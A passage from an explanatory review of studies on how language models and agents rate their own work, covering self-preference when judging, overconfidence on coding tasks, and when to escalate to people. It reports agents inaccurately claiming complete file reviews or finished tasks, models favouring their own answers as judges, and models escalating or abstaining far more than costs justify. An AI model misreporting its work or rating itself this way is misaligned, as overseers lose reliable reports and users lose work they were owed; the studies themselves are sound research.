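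On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 scored itself over 4 points higher out of 100 than a panel of models did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. The two Llama 4 judges were harder on their own failures than on other models' failures. Judges were more biased on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity, which is evidence against familiarity as the main cause. Judges showed much more self-preference when comparing two answers directly than when checking answers against criteria.

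### Ranking medical advice

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared different judges' ratings of the same answer. They took 620 questions that American doctors had asked in the course of their work and had eight models answer each one. The same eight models then ranked all the answers from best to worst, without seeing who wrote them. The main measure was

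rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the rank bias is 3. Writing excellent answers doesn't raise a model's rank bias, because the outside judges see the same answers. In the table, each model's rank for its own answers is calculated from how often it placed its answer above a competitor's. The last column compares the judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 5.

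| Model | Own rank for its answers | Outside judges' rank | Rank bias | Own score minus outside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
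| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. A small part of this gap arises because the outside judges also move their own answers up, which pushes the other answers down. If all judges do this to the same extent, it accounts for about 0.15 of the 1.22 places.

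The two Qwen models ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than other judges did. A simple win rate would have hidden this bias. Claude Opus 5 has a moderate rank bias, but it could hardly have been larger, because outside judges already placed its answers second on average and it almost always placed them first. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers much higher than other judges did but gave them lower scores, probably because it marks all answers strictly. Its scores alone would have suggested that it underrates its own answers.

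Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the models' bias towards their own answers. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible, or about 8% lower. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

This is strong evidence that models rate their own medical advice differently from how other models rate it, but weaker evidence that they rate it wrongly, because the outside judges are also models and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle have identified merits in its answers that the others missed, although it is unlikely that all eight models were right to rate themselves higher. The experiment included no answers written by doctors, so it doesn't show whether a model would rate its own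 advice above a doctor's.

### Model writing and human writing

Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested for "AI–AI bias" using human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They had five models describe the same items, then had each model choose between a human description and a model's, with each pair shown in both orders. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time.

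Because the same five models wrote and chose, the results can also show whether each model had a special preference for its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed them to find out. For each set of descriptions, the premium for a model's own writing is

own-model premium = average share won when writer and chooser are the same model − average share won when they are different models

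For products, models chose the model-written text 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves and 77.5% of the time when another model had, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Every model appears equally often as writer and as chooser in both averages, so neither a writer whose text is popular nor a chooser that picks model text unusually often could have produced the difference.

Across all three sets, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tested whether this could be chance by reassigning which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of these gave a premium at least as large. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest,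 but the calculations use Laurito and colleagues' public data.

The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might behave differently. The kind of text may matter more. Descriptions of the same product draw on the same facts, so there is little to disagree about, while an answer to a medical question reflects what its author believes. Żatuchin found a much larger premium, 14.8 points, in an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answered questions using a retrieved passage and a model-written one. When a model writes a passage to answer a question, the passage repeats the answer the model would already give. Passages by a related model had nearly as large an advantage as the model's own. Agreement with the content would explain both this pattern and Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing results, even if models do not favour an answer because it is their own.

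The preference for model writing over human writing isn't necessarily a mistake, because Laurito and colleagues had no independent standard for which description was better, but the models' preferences clearly differed from people's. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues which found that model judges may favour model-written clinical answers over human ones, apparently because of their length and language. Some long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

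A shared preference for model-written text is harder to correct than self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. If all the judges prefer model-written text, adding more such judges won't help a doctor whose answer is competing with a model's. Patients' outcomes or a blind review by doctors would be a fairer standard.

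## Do agents know how likely their own work is to succeed?

Unlike a quiz answer, an agent's work succeeds only if a long series of steps fits together. A coding agent has to find the right files, understand the problem, change the code and test the change, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the task only 36% of the time. Even if its confidence in each step were perfectly calibrated, that confidence could be a poor guide to whether it will complete the whole task.

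Multiplying the probabilities doesn't solve this, because the steps are rarely independent. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that each step builds on the agent's earlier output, so errors are correlated. Suppose a task has two steps, each with an 80% chance of going right. The agent will complete it 80% of the time if the errors always coincide, 64% if they are independent and 60% if they never coincide. Lin and colleagues also measured the confidence of four models in tasks of up to 50 steps and found that it did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

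Agents also often have to review their own results, because nobody gives them the right answer. Models show overconfidence and ownership bias when answering questions, which is a reason to doubt these reviews.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to fix problems or add features in existing software. The tasks are fairly large, with changes averaging 107 lines across four files. For each task, an agent wrote a patch (a set of code changes). Separate agents running the same model then estimated the chance of success.

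One of these agents made its estimate before the work began. It could read the code but not run or change it. Others saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the working agent's steps, and another reviewed the finished patch. A final reviewer also saw the finished patch, but its instructions were to look for bugs. None of them could see the test results. These are the average estimates:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
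|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After an ordinary review, Gemini 3 Pro gave its patches an average 77% chance of working, but only 22% worked. Its estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between hard and easy tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

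GPT and Gemini overestimated each other's patches as well as their own, so self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues had the two models review each other's patches on 25 of the tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

Seeing the finished patch may even have made the estimates less informative. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting in the underlying software. The reviewer saw a patch that looked sensible and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task difficult.

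### Calibration and telling success from failure

A team with time to check ten patches out of 100 needs to know which ones are likely to fail. Calibration isn't enough for this, since a reviewer that gives every patch the same chance can be perfectly calibrated. The team needs estimates with a high AUROC, which means that successful attempts usually have higher estimates than failed ones. This table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, followed by the AUROC:

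| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 35, 0.62 | 77, 0.53 | 38, 0.64 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 19, 0.53 | 54, 0.64 | 21, 0.52 |
| Ordinary review | 42, 0.58 | 66, 0.51 | 37, 0.55 |
| Review that looks for bugs | 30, 0.55 | 53, 0.57 | 24, 0.64 |

GPT and Claude had their lowest calibration errors in the table three quarters of the way through, but their estimates barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. The estimates had fallen for both, which brought them closer to the true success rate. An agent that called for help whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful attempts about as often as failed ones.

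All three models had a higher AUROC before the work than after an ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. But with only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, none of these differences is statistically significant. GPT's AUROC of 0.62 before the work has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75, so its predictions could be no better than chance or fairly good.

### Why looking for bugs helped

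An ordinary reviewer tends to list a patch's good features and rarely tries to prove it wrong. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told another reviewer to look for problems, such as unusual inputs that the patch would not handle. In one task, an agent wrote a patch that failed. It had added a single line so that a library's search would return an extra book identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw that the line matched the code around it and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function would drop the identifier, so it gave the patch a 25% chance.

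The new instructions lowered the calibration error of all three models by 12 or 13 points. The reviewer may have found real faults, which would lower its estimates mainly for bad patches, or it may have become more pessimistic about every patch. GPT seems to have become more pessimistic overall, since its estimates fell almost as much for patches that worked (11 points) as for patches that failed (12 points). A standard statistical correction of GPT's ordinary reviews did much better, reducing the calibration error to 1 point.

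Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. This suggests that both models found real faults, although either difference could be due to chance. The method costs more, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23, and it doesn't always help. The reviewer looking for bugs in a patch for a faulty login service mentioned only minor concerns and gave it an 85% chance of working, but the patch failed.

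### Deciding whether to take on a task

Overconfidence matters most when failure has serious consequences and the agent could have declined the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before making their prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

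Barkan and colleagues then offered the models contracts for tasks of this kind. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. Each model received nine contracts in a row and could see its earlier decisions and results. The models could solve only half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that perfectly predicted its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

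If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = (2*p* − 1) × $1

To maximize its profit, a model should therefore accept when *p* is above 50%. Suppose it estimates its chance at 75% when the true figure is 40%. By its estimate, accepting earns an average of 50 cents, so it accepts, but it actually loses an average of 20 cents. The decision is correct given the estimate, so the loss comes entirely from the error in the estimate.

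A model can lose money this way even if it can tell easier tasks from harder ones. Here are ten made-up contracts:

| | Estimated chance | True chance | Expected profit per contract | True average profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easier tasks | 85% | 80% | +$0.70 | +$0.60 |
| Five harder tasks | 65% | 20% | +$0.30 | −$0.60 |

The model accepts all ten contracts and predicts a profit of $5, but its true average profit is zero. If it lowered all its estimates by 20 points, its estimates for the harder tasks would fall to 45%. It would decline those tasks and make an average of $3 on the easier ones. It would still be slightly overconfident and no better at ranking the tasks, but its ranking would now affect which contracts it accepts.

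The models that learned from their failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, accepted fewer contracts as they went on. Their profits rose considerably, although they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth one. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and continued to make almost nothing. Greater general ability didn't guarantee learning, as Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model still predicted it would succeed more than half the time, even though it was instructed to treat each failure as a sign of overconfidence.

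Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates. Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. The models were also averse to risk, so a small drop in confidence led them to decline many more contracts. This caution partly offset their overconfidence. In the made-up example, refusing every contract with an estimate below 70% would also have earned $3.

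The evidence for rationality is weaker than it sounds, because the models gave the estimate and the decision in the same short reply, and a model that has just written "40%" is unlikely to write "yes" next to it. In longer work, an agent can identify a problem and carry on regardless. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The correct response was to formally abandon the task for the right reason without inventing a result. The agent identified the obstacle in 84% of the tasks but responded correctly in only 41%.

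Chen, Hayashi and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the instructions and software around the model. The share of correct responses rose from 45% to 94%, but only on the tasks used to choose the improvements. In a second set of experiments, on customer service for a shop, a similar search left the share of correct responses to new impossible tasks at 25%. It also reduced the share of possible tasks the agent completed from 59% to 28%. Training or instructing an agent to stop more often can therefore make it give up on work it could have done.

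### Confidence during a long task

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a related but easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro. After each action, the agent estimated its chance of solving the problem within the limit of 70 actions. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each problem. Models with reasoning turned on gave no better estimates than the others.

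The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, so at first they became better at telling success from failure. But it also rose slowly on problems they failed to solve, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Because confidence rose in both cases, a user who saw it climb from 70% to 90% over an hour might have wrongly taken this as a sign of progress.

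This seems to conflict with Kaddour and colleagues' finding that estimates fell during the work. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the working agent for its own estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent inspect the unfinished work. A separate agent may give a low estimate partly because the patch isn't finished, whereas the working agent is carrying out an approach it chose. Neither study tested this explanation.

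When models research questions on the web, their confidence is a good guide to success only at the end of an attempt. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, answer difficult questions by searching the web. Halfway through the longer attempts, the models were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. Their confidence at that point predicted success only weakly (AUROC of about 0.60). At the end, it was still far too high, averaging 65%, but it was a good guide to which answers were wrong (AUROC of 0.85).

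Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, an agent abandoned its line of search more than eight times per attempt on average, so its early confidence often referred to an approach it later dropped. When three of the models worked on command-line tasks, where an action can change files and is harder to undo, they changed direction less often and their confidence halfway through was more informative, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. For web research, letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence was low produced more right answers for the same number of steps than interrupting it whenever its confidence fell.

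### Predicting accuracy and behaviour

An agent's estimate of its success depends partly on how well the model can predict its own behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) call this self-modeling in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They tested 18 models on nine kinds of question, such as how likely the model is to answer a problem correctly, or whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. They found the right answers to these questions by running the same model on the problem several times.

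In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the model has to give their combined weight, which is 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues then added a note giving Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds, one less than the correct 498. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that they would ignore the note, but GPT-5.5 used the wrong weight in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. The models seem to have worked out what they should do and predicted that they would do it.

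Predictions of accuracy were wrong in similar ways. In a question from a test of social bias, two men enter a clothes shop, and one tries on clothes for a long time while the other stands and watches. The question is which man was not interested in fashion. Zeng and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.7 the official answer, the man who watched, and asked how likely it was to give that answer. It estimated 60% but chose "not enough information" in all five attempts.

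To compare models, Zeng and colleagues calculate a skill score:

skill = score for the model's predictions − score for a simple rule

For predictions of accuracy, the simple rule is to always predict the model's average accuracy. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 over the nine kinds of question. Zeng and colleagues describe this as far below the maximum of 1, but the practical maximum is much lower because the simple rule often scores well. For example, if a model always gets the same 90% of questions right and the other 10% wrong, the rule scores 0.91, so even perfect predictions would have a skill of only 0.09. The results show that models can predict something about their own behaviour, but comparing their skill with 1 exaggerates how much they miss.

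Training can improve these predictions. Zeng and colleagues rewarded three small open models for correct predictions about themselves on about 100 other sets of questions, and all three improved on the original test. Improvement on one kind of question carried over to some other kinds, but not reliably. Training on long conversations improved two of the models' results on the original test and worsened the third's.

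The training may not have taught the models anything special about themselves. After training, a Qwen model could sometimes predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself could. A model that has learned how language models usually behave can predict well without access to its own workings. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs a warning of failure, and a different model might give a better warning.

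*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent's confidence more directly. A small Qwen model carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and stated its confidence at every step. Training used the Brier score to reward confidence that matched the eventual outcome. This reduced the calibration error from 42 points to less than 12 without making the agent less successful. After training, the agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, even at the first step of a task. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, which it would need to do to notice that its current approach wasn't working.

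### Stronger agents

The newest models that Kaddour and Barkan and their colleagues tested came out in late 2025, and agents have since become much more capable. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a small preliminary study of newer agents. The agents had to rebuild a computer program from scratch, using only its manual and a copy they could run but not read. They then rated their work from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their results by an average of 20 points, often giving themselves about 80 whatever their actual score.

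In the next generation, GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for a program that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points, but it passed 96.8% of the tests on average, so it had little room to overrate itself. Its ratings fit the hard-easy effect, and it overrated itself about as much as Sol did on the hardest task, rebuilding the PHP programming language. Both models gave themselves about 70 on that task, but one scored 7 and the other 14.5.

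An agent's final report is also a kind of self-rating, since "done" implies that the work is complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) covers eight leading commercial models and four open ones, which had to review every file in a set. The agents left files unread in 68% of attempts, and in 80% of those they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. The agents did not state how sure they were, so these reports may reflect carelessness or a habit of sounding finished as well as overconfidence.

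*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 69% of the false claims in its collection overstated success. In one case, an agent's changes passed 225 tests and it reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The agent had good evidence that its code worked and mistook this for evidence that the task was complete. Greater programming ability alone may not prevent this mistake.

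The stronger agents of 2026 are therefore probably also overconfident when tasks are hard for them, but not by as much as the older gaps would suggest. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time can't be overconfident by 55 points on average. None of these studies measured how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 rates its own chance of success.

None of these studies shows that a person would have done better. Barkan and colleagues say it would have been far too expensive to have people do the long coding tasks. A programmer who had to judge a 107-line patch without running the tests might also be too optimistic.

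Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to compare themselves with people, but only on speed. Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long. No people did the tasks, so these ratios can't be checked. The models usually overestimated how long they themselves would take. Although GPT-5.5 overrated the quality of its work, for example, it underestimated its speed, expecting to need 72 minutes to rebuild a program when it took 17.5.

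## How does a wrong self-rating change what a model escalates?

An agent that overrates its chance of success will act on some decisions it should have passed to a person, and one that underrates its chance will escalate some it could have handled. But many wrong estimates don't change what the agent does, because the estimate and the true chance are on the same side of the escalation threshold. That threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with asking.

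### The escalation rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the best threshold from two costs. Escalating always costs a person's time, which counts as 1. Acting costs nothing if the model is right and *R* if it is wrong, so *R* is how many times worse a mistake is than asking. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then

expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *R*

The model should act when this is no more than 1, the cost of escalating. Solving for *p* gives the rule:

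act if *p* ≥ 1 − 1/*R*

The threshold is 50% if a wrong loan decision costs twice as much as asking the loan officer, 75% if it costs four times as much, and 98% if it costs fifty times as much. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to answer.

The table shows four wrong estimates at *R* = 4, where the threshold is 75%:

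| True chance | Estimate | Decision | Expected cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | Act | 1.2 | 1 |
| 85% | 70% | Escalate | 1 | 0.6 |
| 85% | 95% | Act | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 65% | Escalate | 1 | 1 |

The first model is overconfident and acts when it should ask. The second asks unnecessarily because it is underconfident. The other two make the right decision because each one's estimate is on the same side of the threshold as its true chance, even though the last model overestimates its chance by 25 points.

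When an error in the self-rating does change the decision, the extra cost is *R* times the distance between the true chance of being right and the threshold. In the first row, that is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. Overconfidence therefore adds the most cost when mistakes cost the most. At *R* = 50, a model that is right 90% of the time but estimates 99% will act at an expected cost of 5, when asking would have cost 1.

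DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also show that a constant bias has the same effect as a different threshold. If a model always overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points and escalates when its estimate is below 75%, it escalates only when its true chance is below 65%. If its true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the average loss per case is 0.75 with accurate estimates, 0.79 with a bias of 10 points in either direction, and 0.91 with a bias of 20 points. Doubling the bias quadruples the added loss, because it changes twice as many decisions and the average mistake adds twice as much loss.

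A constant bias is easy to correct by moving the threshold by the same amount, but errors that vary with the kind of case are harder to correct. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy most on loan applications, by 38 points, and overestimated it most on Wikipedia comments, by 27 points. With errors of that size and *R* = 4, it would needlessly escalate loan decisions it gets right 90% of the time and wrongly act on comments it gets right only 60% of the time.

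### Measuring the threshold and the self-rating

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested two models each from the Qwen, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Besides the loan decisions, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. All the data came from records of what people actually did.

In the main condition, the prompt included a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The hint gave the language model a known level of accuracy to work with. As in the loan example, the language model made its prediction before choosing to act or escalate. The prompt didn't mention any costs.

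DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted how often each model escalated at each level of hint accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold. They then removed the hints, and if a model escalated as often as it had with hints that were 85% accurate, they inferred that it rated its own accuracy at 85%.

This inference assumes that the threshold stays the same without the hint. A model might escalate less because the prompt no longer contains a reminder that predictions can be wrong, and the inferred self-rating would then be too high. The estimate is also imprecise for a model whose escalation rate hardly changes with accuracy, since a small difference in the rate then means a large difference in the inferred self-rating.

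All eight models escalated less when the hints were more accurate, but their thresholds differed widely. The last column shows the cost ratio for which each threshold would be the best one:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching *R* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
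| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line never falls to 50%, so the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right, which no cost ratio justifies. The other thresholds can't be called wrong, because the models had no information about costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get an agent that acts as if mistakes were about a fifth as expensive.

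The models' self-ratings were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-ratings ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

### An overconfident model can still be cautious

The models' self-ratings were largely independent of their escalation thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-rating but still escalated most of its cases. GPT-5-mini was underconfident in most conditions but had the lowest threshold, so it acted readily. Qwen3.5 9B was overconfident and had a low threshold, while Llama 3.3 70B was underconfident and had a very high one. Eight models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but they show that a model's self-rating is a poor guide to how often it will escalate.

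Correcting only a model's self-rating can make its decisions worse. If Mixtral lowered its estimate of its own accuracy from 97% to the true figure, it would escalate even more often, and it already escalated too often at any cost ratio. The same correction would help Qwen3.5 9B whenever mistakes are serious, because its overconfidence and its low threshold both lead it to act instead of escalating.

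This independence holds across models, but within a single model, confidence does influence whether it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models factual multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence, measured beforehand without that option, was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than the difficulty of the question was. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

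To test whether confidence affects the choice to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues altered it inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They compared the model's internal activity on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They then added the difference to its activity on new questions, or subtracted it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Changing the model's confidence did not add to its knowledge, so as abstention fell, wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to about 43%. They estimate that two thirds of the effect came through changed confidence and about a quarter through a changed threshold for answering.

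A single sentence can have a similar effect. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of a model's reasoning, just before it chose between answering and calling a tool for help. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, models typically called for help about 21 percentage points more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

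The extra calls for help mostly went to the wrong questions. Only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate. A decision counted as appropriate if the model asked for help with a question it had failed on its own, or answered without help when it had got the question right. Choosing questions at random would have scored only 2 percentage points lower.

Some escalation may have little to do with confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of their models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models escalated 68% to 98% of these with hints and 71% to 100% without. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as the models recognizing that such questions are uncertain, but it could also be a habit of escalating ethical questions. Without hints, Mixtral's accuracy dropped from 65% to 40%, but it escalated slightly less.

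### Telling a model what a mistake costs

If the self-rating and the threshold are separate, a developer could set the threshold by stating in the prompt how bad each outcome would be. Several experiments suggest that this often fails. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave questions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a stated penalty. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and with a penalty of 100, at least 99% sure. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence and their rate of abstaining hardly changed.

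Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score from −0.69 to almost 0, the score for always abstaining. Gemini 3 Flash improved from −0.52 to −0.17. Gemini's remaining loss must come from its self-rating, because a calibrated model that followed the rule would not lose points on average. Its stated confidence averaged 89%, so it still answered many questions that it got wrong.

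Moon tested the effect of an instruction's wording separately from the effect of the threshold it states. The experiment gave 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a prompt that stated the threshold and the score for abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than 1 point, when it should have increased it. A high abstention or escalation rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the threshold in its instructions.

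Giving these models an accurate self-rating didn't help either. Moon gave them the exact probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.04.

Saxena and Upadhyay made the choice even easier by offering an expert who was free to consult and always right, so a model should always ask. The nine models still answered 19% to 96% of the questions themselves, depending on the model and the task. They had failed 11% to 45% of those questions when working alone.

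Larger models and models that reason for longer make better use of information about how bad a wrong answer is compared with escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to the prompt saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. They also tested longer reasoning, with and without this sentence. A decision counted as correct if the model acted when the accuracy given by the hint was above 75% and escalated when it was below.

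| Correct decisions | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Without the cost information, a model can't infer the 75% threshold, so the first and third rows mainly show how close its own threshold was. The more useful comparison, between the second and fourth rows, shows that when the models were given the cost information, more reasoning raised the share of correct decisions by 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Without that information, reasoning made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, so its decisions were no better.

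Training worked best, when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on worked calculations. For example, a hint that is 70% accurate is wrong 30% of the time. If *R* = 4, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the model should escalate because 1.2 is more than 1. The trained model made the right decision in nearly every test, including every test about films, which its training did not cover.

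That success depended on the hint, which stated the model's accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed it, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. This did little harm when the cost ratio was very high, because the model should then escalate whether its accuracy is 60% or 85%. With *R* = 4, the invented figures were close to the threshold and usually above it, and only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct. The training had corrected the threshold but left the self-rating as unreliable as before. An agent in real use is seldom told its accuracy, so it would need a good estimate from another source.

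### Estimating success during the work

An estimate of whether a model will succeed could come from how it produces its answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes a separate program that monitors a model as it writes. The program tracks signals such as how sure the model is of each next token, and it has learned how these signals relate to success from earlier tasks with known results. It updates the estimated chance of success after every token and hands the task over when the estimate falls below a threshold. Shaikh calls this self-escalation, but the task goes to a stronger model, not a person.

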